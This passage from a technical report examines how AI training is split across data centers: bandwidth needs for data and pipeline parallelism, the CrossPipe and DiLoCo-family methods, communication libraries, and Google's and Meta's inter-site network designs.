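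A fairly slow link can keep up with training. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 13 seconds of a 20-second step. If software spread the exchange evenly over those 13 seconds, the link would need only about 1.2 terabits per second, less than two of the 100,000 accelerators could send together. With the five-second step in Epoch AI's feasibility study, it would need about 5 terabits per second. Meta's range of oversubscription within a region, 1:3 to 1:8, would give the example cluster between 5 and 13 petabits per second, over a thousand times as much.

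The cost of idle accelerators is part of the explanation. Waiting for one second in every 20 wastes 5% of the cluster's time, equivalent to leaving 5,000 accelerators idle. Even the 0.16-second transfer at 100 terabits per second would waste the equivalent of 800 accelerators if none of it overlapped with computation. Operators also need capacity for bursts well above the average, because software never spreads its traffic perfectly evenly.

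Real jobs also send more than the minimum. Some engineers keep gradients at four bytes for accuracy, which doubles every figure in the table. Meta's usual method, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), saves memory by dividing the parameters among a group of accelerators. Each accelerator fetches the parameters it lacks when it needs them. When the group covers several buildings, both parameters and gradients cross the link.

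The most important reason is probably flexibility. A link of 1.2 terabits per second would suit one model, trained in one way, with no other traffic. Operators want to run several jobs at once, move data between sites and change the model's design, and some designs favor pipeline parallelism. A pipeline can send much more than the 1 TB in the example. If it has eight stages, four at each site, and the model's layers are assigned to the stages in rotation, each token crosses the link 24 times in a 100-layer model, and the traffic rises to 24 TB each way. Sending this takes about two seconds at 100 terabits per second, compared with 0.02 seconds at 9 petabits per second.

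### When a pipeline should cross instead

The two kinds of traffic grow with different things. Gradient traffic is proportional to the number of parameters, while pipeline traffic is proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the width of the model. For a pipeline that crosses the link once in each pass, they are equal when

tokens per step = number of parameters / width

With fewer tokens than that, the pipeline sends less. With more, data parallelism does. For the example model the threshold is 61 million tokens. Chen and colleagues list the same ratio for several published models:

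| Model | Type | Parameters | Tokens per step at which traffic is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Dense | 33 billion | 6.4 million |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture of experts | 47 billion | 11.4 million |
| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 406 billion | 24.8 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | Mixture of experts | 685 billion | 95.6 million |

A pipeline split between sites sends less data than data parallelism when the number of tokens per step is below a threshold. Adding experts raises this threshold because it adds parameters without making the model wider. Each additional crossing between sites lowers it. In the example, a pipeline that crosses 24 times would send less than data parallelism only below about 2.5 million tokens per step.

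Meta's experiments fit this pattern. With a 17-billion-parameter dense model, Li and colleagues found little difference between running data parallelism and pipeline parallelism across the link up to an oversubscription of 1:4, but data parallelism was 28.47% faster at 1:16. Halving the batch from 176 sequences to 88 closed the gap, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster. With a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 128 GPUs, pipeline parallelism across the link was 49.4% faster at 1:16 when the model had 128 experts. In a simulation of Meta's 100,000-GPU dense job, it was never much faster than data parallelism and was up to 6.6% slower.

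Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pipeline is generally the better choice between data centers. In their simulation of Llama 3 405B at two sites, the pipeline was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried only 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) per second. The advantage became negligible above 1,024 gigabytes (about 8 terabits) per second. They assumed that none of the gradient exchange between sites overlapped with computation, although Meta and NVIDIA both overlap the two. This assumption exaggerates the pipeline's advantage, most of all on medium-speed links, where much of the exchange could take place during computation.

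Sites should divide a training job by data parallelism when the model is dense and the link between them is well built. Pipeline parallelism makes more sense when the model has many experts, the batch is small, or the link has very little capacity.

### How CrossPipe schedules a pipeline

A pipeline that spans a long link needs a different schedule. In the common one-forward-one-backward (1F1B) schedule, each stage alternates between the forward pass of one microbatch and the backward pass of another, in a fixed order designed for almost instant communication. With two sites, some chains of dependent work cross the link repeatedly, and the number of crossings grows with the number of microbatches. A small delay per crossing therefore adds up over the step, and idle gaps spread through the pipeline.

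Chen and colleagues built CrossPipe to plan around those gaps. It starts from a simple model of the link:

time to deliver a message = α + β × size

Here α is the delay and β is the time to send one byte, the inverse of the bandwidth. If several messages are ready at once, the later ones also wait for the earlier ones to enter the link. CrossPipe measures the running time and memory use of each stage during one training step and combines these measurements with the link model to predict how long any schedule would take.

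The backward pass consists of two calculations. One finds the gradient for a layer's input, which the preceding stage needs before it can continue. The other finds the gradient for the layer's own parameters, which no other stage needs, so CrossPipe can postpone this calculation and run it when the stage would otherwise be idle.

CrossPipe has two ways to build a schedule. The first uses an optimization solver to choose a start time for every calculation and message, making the training step as short as possible. No operation may start before its data arrives, no accelerator or link may handle two operations at once, and no accelerator may exceed its memory. The solver becomes slow when a pipeline has many stages, so CrossPipe also has a faster, "greedy" method. This method divides each calculation into small pieces and repeatedly gives work to whichever stage can start soonest. It prioritizes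 forward passes while the pipeline fills, alternates forward and backward passes in the middle, and prioritizes backward passes at the end. In most of the simulated conditions, the greedy schedules matched the solver's.

Chen and colleagues tested CrossPipe on Alps, a supercomputer with NVIDIA GH200 chips, and imitated the long link in software by delaying messages between groups of chips. The larger of their two models had layers the size of Llama 3 70B's and ran on 32 chips in eight pipeline stages. They added delays of up to twice the time a stage needed for one forward pass, and separately slowed the transfers by as much. For each schedule, they measured 64 steps and kept the fastest to reduce the effect of network noise.

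CrossPipe cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with conventional schedules under the same memory limit. The largest saving came with the larger model, when each transfer took twice as long as a forward pass. The saving fell to 21.9% when the conventional schedules also used CrossPipe's better message timing, so part of the gain came from that timing rather than from reordering the work.

Doubling the activation memory and the batch size reduced the time further. With a long delay but adequate bandwidth, the larger model then took 0.115 seconds per microbatch, about the same as the best conventional schedule with no delay (0.118 seconds). When transfers were slow as well, the best time was 0.145 seconds, so scarce bandwidth was harder to hide than delay. Spreading the same pipeline over four sites raised the time to 0.178 seconds.

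These gains apply mainly to links with far longer delays and much less bandwidth per GPU than the example's. The test used delays of 19 to 76 milliseconds, equivalent to 3,800 to 15,200 km of fiber, while the delay at 100 km is half a millisecond. Chen and colleagues estimate that their slowest transfers represent about 105 gigabits per second shared by 16 copies of the model, which would be 512 GPUs. Each GPU at one site would then have about 0.4 gigabits per second. The example cluster would have 2 gigabits per second for each accelerator on a 100-terabit link and 180 on a 9-petabit one. CrossPipe is more useful to someone renting GPUs in two cloud regions than to a company that builds its own fiber routes.

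Its general lesson about crossings still applies. Li and colleagues compared two of Meta's own schedules on the 17-billion-parameter model. One returns from the last stage to the first several times per microbatch, which keeps the GPUs busier but uses the link more often. The other is V-shaped, running down the stages and back up again. The schedule with more returns was faster at low oversubscription, but the V-shaped one was faster beyond about 1:8.

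Because so many of these choices interact, Meta also wrote ScaleAcross Explorer, a program that searches for the fastest combination of parallelism, schedule and microbatch size. On small test clusters, it often found large improvements over Meta's production settings, up to 64.62%. In simulations of the 100,000-GPU job, which already had data parallelism in the right place, the improvement was between 1.04% and 8.1%.

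### Collective libraries for long links

Engineers usually call a collective communication library for these exchanges instead of programming each message themselves. The library determines what each accelerator sends and where. The usual library for NVIDIA GPUs is NCCL, which its developers originally tuned for single data centers.

Many collectives in NCCL use a ring, in which each GPU passes data to the next. If the ring is ordered without regard to location, the data may cross between sites many times. NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive* describes an option that first arranges the GPUs within each site into a chain, then connects the chains into a ring. A ring over two sites then crosses the link only twice, once in each direction, and each additional site adds two crossings.

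NCCL runs several rings at once, and they may all cross between sites at the same server. In NVIDIA's example, a server with four 400-gigabit network cards would then need 1.6 terabits per second between sites. Spreading the rings over different servers means each crossing needs only 400 gigabits per second. Long links can still require manual tuning, as Li and colleagues found for a 2 GB all-reduce among 16 GPUs once the fiber was longer than 100 km.

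*SCALE-CCL* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses links whose available capacity changes while a job is running. Traffic on a wide-area network can go from almost nothing to a link's full capacity within seconds. An earlier tool, TE-CCL, computes nearly ideal schedules, but too slowly to keep up with these changes. It took 600 to 1,300 seconds when each GPU's data was split into four pieces and more than an hour with eight.

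SCALE-CCL uses quick local rules instead. It cuts the data into pieces, and each GPU or router keeps a queue for every neighbor and spreads the pieces across these queues. If the same piece is in two queues for the other site, SCALE-CCL keeps the copy with the shorter expected delay and deletes the other. Whenever a transfer starts or finishes, it updates the queues and chooses what to send next. In the tests, it built every schedule in under a second.

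Xiong and colleagues evaluated it on a modeled network of two data centers with four GPUs each. Over a range of long-distance delays, its transfers took at most 8.9% longer than TE-CCL's. In one case, with 16 MB of data split into two pieces and the sites 100 km apart, it finished in 5.3 milliseconds, while NCCL took 14.3 milliseconds.

The test covered only the all-gather, which copies data without adding it up, so SCALE-CCL is not yet a replacement for the gradient exchange. The version of NCCL used for comparison did not account for the wide-area network when choosing routes, so the gap might be smaller with NVIDIA's cross-site option. Eight GPUs are too few to show whether local rules would still work well with tens of thousands.

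### Reinforcement learning at two sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. After a model has learned from existing text, developers often improve it by having it answer questions, scoring the answers and adjusting its parameters to make good answers more likely. One group of GPUs can generate answers while another trains the model. The questions, answers and scores are small. The updated parameters are much larger, but they travel only one way, from the training GPUs to the GPUs that generate answers.

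*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system ByteDance uses for this transfer. Generating answers can take more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning, so companies look for additional GPUs wherever they have them. The most suitable ones may be in another data center, because companies buy GPUs in batches and install them in different places. Updates typically come every few minutes to tens of minutes, far less often than the gradient exchanges in ordinary training.

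The simplest arrangement sends the parameters separately to every copy of the model at the second site, so the same data crosses the link several times. TensorHub instead sends the data between sites once and distributes it locally, as the two-level all-reduce does. It keeps a central record of which GPUs hold which version of the parameters. The first copy at the second site fetches the new version over the long link, and the others then get it from that copy over the fast local network. The others keep using the old version until the first transfer is complete.

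ByteDance tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model, using 16 GPUs for training in one data center and eight for generating answers in another. Each machine had a 200-gigabit connection to the other site. With the older system, every GPU at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters. With TensorHub, the two GPUs holding the first copy waited 2.5 seconds and the other six waited about 0.45 seconds. A complete training step took 60 seconds, down from 68.

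TensorHub can also receive the parameters into CPU memory while the GPUs are still working. The first copy then waited only 0.21 seconds to load them from there. In total, GPUs at the second site spent up to 19 times less time waiting than with the older system.

The test was small, and Ye and colleagues do not give the distance between the data centers, so it is mainly evidence about saving bandwidth. Part of the improvement came from comparison with a wasteful baseline that sent the same parameters four times. The approach should still suit much larger models. The example model's parameters occupy 2 TB, which a 1-terabit-per-second link could deliver in 16 seconds. If updates came every ten minutes, the transfer would take less than 3% of the time between them, even without copying in the background.

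## Training with less frequent exchange between sites

In exact data parallelism, the example cluster's two sites exchange 2 TB of gradients in each direction at every step. They could instead train separately for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. The best-known way to do this is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (*DiLoCo*, 2023) adapted it from federated learning, which trains one model on many separate stores of data without bringing the data together.

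### One round of DiLoCo

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and M for the number of sites. All the sites begin a round with the same θ.

1. Each site m trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, without contacting the others. It ends with parameters θ_m.
2. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
3. The sites average these changes in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
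4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and v is a running sum of the changes from earlier rounds, starting at zero. μ (usually 0.9) sets how much of v carries over. This standard rule is called Nesterov momentum. Every site then starts the next round from θ_new.

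Suppose one parameter starts at 10 and two sites lower it to 9.4 and 9.0. The average decrease is 0.8, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 9.2. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, the outer optimizer lowers it by 0.61 in the first round, to 9.39. If the average decrease is the same in the next round, the optimizer lowers the parameter by 0.87, because momentum builds up when successive changes are in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly by comparison.

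Each site uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models, as its inner optimizer. AdamW keeps records of recent gradients for every parameter, and the sites never send these records across the link. After the first step of a round, the sites calculate gradients for slightly different models, so DiLoCo gives a different result from exact training.

The 2023 experiments used eight workers, a model of 150 million parameters and H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same computation and data. Perplexity rose slowly at first as the workers communicated less often, and was 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, 2,500 times fewer than the model in the example.

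### Average traffic and peak traffic

With H = 100 and 20-second steps, the sites in the example exchange their 2 TB once every 2,000 seconds instead of once every 20. Average traffic in each direction falls by a factor of H, from 800 gigabits per second to 8.

However, all 2 TB become ready at the same moment, and in the original method the sites stop training until the exchange is complete. The share of time they spend training is

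H × t / (H × t + D / B)

where t is the length of a step, D is the data sent each way and B is the link's capacity. On a link of 8 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 2,000 seconds, so the accelerators would be idle half the time. To limit the waiting to 1%, the link would have to finish in about 20 seconds, which takes 0.8 terabits per second, compared with about 1.2 for exact data parallelism. DiLoCo on its own therefore cuts average traffic by 99% but the necessary capacity by only about a third.

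*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for simulated training of Llama 3 405B. With H = 100, the bandwidth needed to keep accelerators busy half the time fell from 126.5 to 2.0 gigabits per second. At the highest utilization simulated, the required bandwidth fell only from 323.8 to 126.5 gigabits per second.

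### Sending the model in pieces

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the peak with three changes:

- They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and gave every fragment its own place in the schedule. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges, but the sites never send the whole model at once.
- Training continues while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives a step or more later, each site merges it with its own version, which has moved in the meantime.
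- Each change takes only four bits: one for its sign and three for its size, rounded to a power of two. The sites still add the changes up at full precision.

Suppose the example model's 100 layers form 25 fragments. With H = 100, the sites exchange one fragment every four steps. At two bytes per entry a fragment is 80 GB, and at four bits it is 20 GB. If each transfer takes one 20-second step, the requirements are:

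| Method | Average traffic each way | Link capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data parallelism | 800 Gb/s | About 1,200 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, waiting 1% of the time | 8 Gb/s | About 800 Gb/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, two bytes per entry | 8 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, four bits per entry | 2 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |

The last figure is 1% of one accelerator's network bandwidth.

In their main comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo sent 400 times less data than data parallelism, with H accounting for a factor of 100 and compression for a factor of four. Both methods reached a final loss, a measure of prediction error, of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two question-answering tests but lower on a third, ARC-Easy, with 41.9 against 44.2 for data parallelism.

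DiLoCo also needs more memory because each site must store the outer parameters and their momentum. These take up two-thirds as much memory as the parameters and AdamW optimizer state combined. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in CPU memory and load one fragment at a time. For a model of 100 billion parameters, memory use on the accelerators would then increase by about 2%.

The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with H = 30 and Streaming DiLoCo's own settings. Merging the whole model with an out-of-date version seems much riskier than merging a small part of it.

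### Sites that do not wait for each other

In Streaming DiLoCo, all sites still have to keep pace, so a slow or broken one delays the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their system divides the accelerators into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model.

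The learners train continuously. At each step, the syncer collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the learners that have reported, combines their changes and sends the result back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last exchange. It can proceed with just one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out until it recovers.

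That brief wait affects model quality. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPUs, a model with 2 billion parameters averaged 54.4 on text tests when the syncer always waited for every learner. The average was 51.4 when the syncer proceeded with the first learner to report, and 55.3 when it waited briefly. Scores on image tests fell further without the wait, from 37.6 to 25.7.

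*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four US regions (the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains), with a bandwidth of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run went about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each exchange fitted within a training step. This is good evidence that the method works over real long-distance links.

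The announcement also describes the system as more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The baseline was data parallelism over the same slow links, a comparison the paper calls "somewhat contrived" because a large project would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. Another prominent comparison, 198 gigabits per second for data parallelism and 0.84 for Decoupled DiLoCo, comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, and the lower figure includes four-bit compression.

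With the same settings, the example model would send about 83 GB at every 20-second step, or 33 gigabits per second without compression. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes the project as research into using idle capacity across Google's data centers.

### Compression and training over the internet

Four bits per entry appears close to the limit for simple rounding. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested lower precision on a model with 2 billion parameters. Relative to 16 bits, the loss rose by 0.09% at four bits, 32% at two and 83% at one.

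SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, goes further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its rule for each participant:

c = β × e_old + Δ_m

sent = Q(Top-k(c))

e_new = c − sent

Here e is the part of earlier changes that the participant has not yet sent, and β (0.95) makes it fade slowly. Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block, and Q rounds them to two bits. Two bits are probably enough here because the participant saves the remainder in e.

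SparseLoCo sends 64 of the 4,096 entries in each block. Each entry sent takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits. Sending all the entries at four bytes each would take 131,072 bits, which gives the compression ratio of 146 that Lidin and colleagues report. Compared with the two-byte gradients in the example, the ratio is 73, so the 2 TB exchange would shrink to about 27 GB.

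Groups outside the large AI companies use these methods to train over the internet, where exact data parallelism is hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that it would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek V3 that way. Lidin and colleagues compare three of the larger runs, including their own:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | How it reduced traffic | MMLU score (chance is 25) |
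|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | DiLoCo with H = 100 and eight-bit changes | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Heavily compressed updates at every step | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | SparseLoCo with H = 30 | 67.1 |

Up to 20 participants trained Covenant-72B at once, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Anyone with the hardware could join, and a validator program scored each contribution by how much it improved the model on sample text. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time.

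The network was probably faster than Lidin and colleagues suggest. They say each node was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. By their compression figures, each participant had to download a total of about 300 gigabits from 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Finishing in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second, which is about the speed of Google's test and far faster than most home connections.

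Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lower on several other tests. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023 and trained it on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. Nobody trained the same model on the same text at a single site, so these scores do not show how much the method reduced the model's quality.

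Two other projects have passed 100 billion parameters. In 2025 the company 0G demonstrated the DiLoCoX training framework at 107 billion parameters and reported 357 times less communication than an ordinary all-reduce. In 2026 Macrocosmos ran Orion-100B on 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centers, at about 65% of the speed of centralized training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Unless the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, 48 A100s would need about three years to train it on a trillion tokens, so the run is mainly evidence about size and speed.

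Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that the DiLoCo approach requires every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, this meant renting GPUs at about $50 per hour. This requirement is not a problem for the example cluster, where each site has room for ten copies.

### The cost in model quality

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with data parallelism, using the same model and the same number of tokens for both. They set H to 30 and gave each model 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was:

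| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Quality falls as the number of sites grows, but it falls less for larger models. This advantage of size is clear up to 2.4 billion parameters. Above that, the penalty for four sites rose slightly, from 0.18% at 4 billion to 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for these two models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, which may explain the rise.

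DiLoCo's small advantage at two sites comes partly from its outer optimizer, which also helps a single site. At 2.4 billion parameters, a single site using the outer optimizer had 0.4% lower loss than data parallelism, and two sites had 0.3% higher loss than that single site. At 10 billion parameters, there was no measurable difference in loss between one site and two.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.0953. Computing grows with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models are also trained on more text. A loss 0.29% higher is therefore equivalent to training with about 6% less computing, and a loss 1.1% higher to training with about 20% less.

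Loss also rises with H. Charles and colleagues tried values from 1 to 300 and found that loss increased with each step up, except that H = 1 did worst. The increases were smaller for larger models, which is encouraging for a trillion-parameter model at H = 100, but that is an extrapolation from far smaller models.

Training gets harder with more sites partly because their changes to the model point in very different directions. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that these changes were almost at right angles to one another, so the average of M changes is about 1/√M as long as each one, or about a quarter as long with 16 learners. To correct for this, they average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The image score was still lower than the 37.6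 they got with eight learners.

With eight learners and 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. Results after further training were mixed. A 5-billion-parameter model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test (18.6 instead of 21.4), but much higher on grade-school math (35.4 instead of 23.8). Outside Google, Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than data parallelism, a result Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge. Equal quality is therefore not guaranteed, even for small models.

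All of these tests are far smaller than frontier training runs. A common estimate of the computing in a training run is six operations per parameter per token. By that measure, the largest direct comparison here used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and the two methods scored almost the same. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025, used 288 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Its training took over 1,700 times as much computing as that 5-billion-parameter model's and about 110 times as much as Covenant-72B's.

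### Whether algorithms can replace bandwidth

Douillard argues that data centers already have connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so a company can train across regions without building a new network. He adds that it can use spare accelerators wherever they are and combine different generations in one job. Streaming DiLoCo's simulations suggest that such connections would also be enough for larger models. In the simulations, a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept accelerators busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, because each training step also takes longer for larger models. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

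The mix of work in large clusters also makes slower links more practical. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt feasibility study considered a pure pre-training run as a worst case. Epoch AI expected much of the computing in practice to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to spread over several sites.

Operators still have good reasons to prefer exact synchronous training. It gives the same result as training at a single site, so engineers can reuse settings and experience from earlier runs. With DiLoCo, they must also choose the outer learning rate, H and the number of sites well. This objection has weakened because Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate hardly depends on model size, so engineers can tune it on small models. In asynchronous versions, the result also depends on which learners report in time. Google's system has to record every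 such event so that engineers can exactly replay a run when they look for a fault.

Cost is a stronger reason. In Epoch AI's study, the data centers and GPUs cost about $240 billion, and the network would cost about $2.1 billion even with optical transceivers added. By the fitted formula, a 0.1% higher loss is equivalent to wasting 2% of the computing, or about $5 billion of that investment. A company would need to be very sure that DiLoCo doesn't reduce model quality at its scale before it gave up the faster network to save money. That may be true with two sites, but nobody has shown it for a model anywhere near a trillion parameters.

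Operators want petabit links mainly for flexibility, since exact gradient exchange needs only a tiny part of that capacity. DiLoCo could reduce that part to 8 gigabits per second, but operators would still have most of their reasons for wanting a fast link, because changing how one job combines its gradients doesn't affect the link's other uses.

DiLoCo is more useful where a fast link does not exist or would take years to build. An operator with spare accelerators in four regions can train on them over its existing connections. Even if the resulting model is slightly worse, the operator has gained from hardware that would otherwise have been idle. The operator in the example only needs to provide 100 km of fiber between two large sites, so exact training is the safer choice there.

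## Laying out the network between sites and sizing its links

For exact training over the example's 100 km of fiber, each site needs a network that can gather traffic from 50,000 accelerators and pass it to the long link. Google sends training traffic between sites over the general-purpose network that also connects its accelerators to storage, while Meta has built an extra layer of switches for this traffic above the networks that join its GPUs.

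### Google's three layers

Google's current design serves the TPU 8t, an eighth-generation training chip that it announced in April 2026. The first layer joins 9,600 chips into a pod. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the pod as a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects directly to its neighbors and the end of every row connects back to its start. Optical switches can divide the grid into smaller pieces or replace a failed chip with a spare.

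The second layer, Virgo, joins up to 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods. It has two levels of switches and is non-blocking, so half of the chips can send to the other half at full speed. Its bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two equal halves of the network, is 47 petabits per second. That is about 700 gigabits per second for each sending chip if Google counts traffic in one direction, or 350 if it counts both. Virgo consists of several parallel networks, called planes, with separate control systems, so a fault in one leaves the others working.

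Jupiter, the third layer, connects the racks to storage, ordinary computers and Google's wide-area network. Siman-Tov and Singh also assign this layer to training runs across sites. Jupiter's separation from Virgo is new. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that earlier TPUs used Google's general data-center network for this traffic. Google therefore trained Gemini 2.5 across data centers without a dedicated fabric like Virgo.

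Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect more than one million TPUs at multiple sites into one training cluster. That many chips would fill at least eight Virgo fabrics. For NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, they give limits of 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across sites, or 12 full data centers. These are design limits from a product launch, which included no example of a job that size. Koley and Singh describe scaling to a million chips as near-linear but give neither measurements nor the capacity between any two sites.

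Koley and Singh say that Virgo can extend across several data centers, so neighboring buildings may share one Virgo fabric while Jupiter and the wide-area network cover longer distances. This makes the boundary between Virgo and Jupiter less clear than a three-layer description suggests.

### From a chip at one site to a chip at another

Suppose a TPU has to exchange gradients with its counterpart in another city. Google's descriptions of the separate layers imply roughly this route:

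1. The chips at the first site add up their gradients over the pod links and Virgo, as in a two-level all-reduce, so that only the site's total has to leave.
2. A network card reads the chip's part of that total directly from its memory, using a form of RDMA that Google calls TPUDirect.
3. The data leaves the rack through its connection to Jupiter, which carries it to the edge of the site.
4. Routers send it over the wide-area network. Google divides this network into shards, each with its own control and management systems, to keep a fault in one shard from spreading.
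5. At the second site, Jupiter carries the data to the right rack, and a network card passes it to the chip.

Google describes direct memory access for traffic between TPUs in general, so it may not work the same way over the whole long-distance route.

This arrangement lets Google use one network for training, storage and other traffic between sites, but a burst of gradients can compete with other users' data for bandwidth. Koley and Singh say Google manages these bursts in real time to divide bandwidth fairly among users. Meta's design keeps more of the path separate from ordinary traffic.

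### Meta's backend aggregation layer

Each data center building in Meta's Llama 4 cluster had three levels of switches. Rack switches joined the GPUs in a rack, cluster switches joined the racks in a zone, and aggregator switches joined the zones. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta linked the buildings by connecting the aggregator switches in each one directly to those in every other. Such a mesh becomes unwieldy as the number of buildings grows, since five buildings need 10 sets of links and 20 buildings need 190.

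Meta's newer design, backend aggregation (BAG), adds a layer of large switches above the buildings' own networks. Each building then needs links only to its BAG switches, which connect to one another. Meta puts the capacity between BAG layers at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions. The upper figure is about equal to the capacity between the two halves of a full Virgo fabric.

Meta's *10x backbone* (October 2025) reported that the link between one pair of AI sites had twice the capacity of the entire global backbone the company had built over ten years.

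BAG can link local networks of two kinds. In a Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric, a switch sends data only after the receiving side has made room for it. A group of edge switches in each building connects this fabric to BAG, and Meta shows an example with five buildings. In a Non-Scheduled Fabric, switches forward data without waiting for the receiving side to make room, and the top level of switches connects directly to BAG.

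Meta places several BAG layers around a region instead of one central hub, and each layer serves only some of the local networks. This keeps the cables from the buildings short, which matters because the switches in a Non-Scheduled Fabric have little memory for buffering packets. The BAG switches have deep buffers to handle the long links.

### Planar and spread layouts

Meta connects the BAG layers of two regions in either a planar or a spread layout, depending on the size of the sites and the fiber available.

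Suppose each region has eight BAG switches. In a planar layout, switch 1 in the first region connects only to switch 1 in the second, switch 2 to switch 2, and so on. Engineers have only eight connections to manage and can easily see which equipment a fault affects. However, if switch 1 fails in the first region, switch 1 in the second has no direct link to the first region.

In a full spread layout, every switch connects to all eight switches at the other end, using 64 smaller groups of links. If one switch fails, the network still loses an eighth of its total capacity, but every working switch keeps at least seven-eighths of its links, so data that reaches any of them can still cross.

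Spreading the links preserves little extra capacity. If switch 1 fails in one region and switch 2 in the other, the planar layout loses 25% of its capacity and the spread layout loses about 23%. The spread layout's main advantage is that traffic needs less rerouting inside each region after a failure. For a large, long-running job, this benefit is worth the extra cabling if the operator has enough fiber and can keep track of the connections.

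### Routing and encryption

Failures and uneven construction leave some paths with more capacity than others. Meta's BAG switches exchange routes using eBGP, a protocol routers use to share which destinations they can reach with neighboring routers. The switches also advertise the bandwidth of each path, so that a switch can send more traffic over paths with more capacity.

Suppose a switch has two paths to the other region, one with eight working links and one with four. If it splits traffic equally, the smaller path is full once each path carries four links' worth, and a third of the total capacity remains unused. Unequal-cost multipath routing lets the switch send two-thirds of the traffic over the larger path and one-third over the smaller, so it can use all 12 links.

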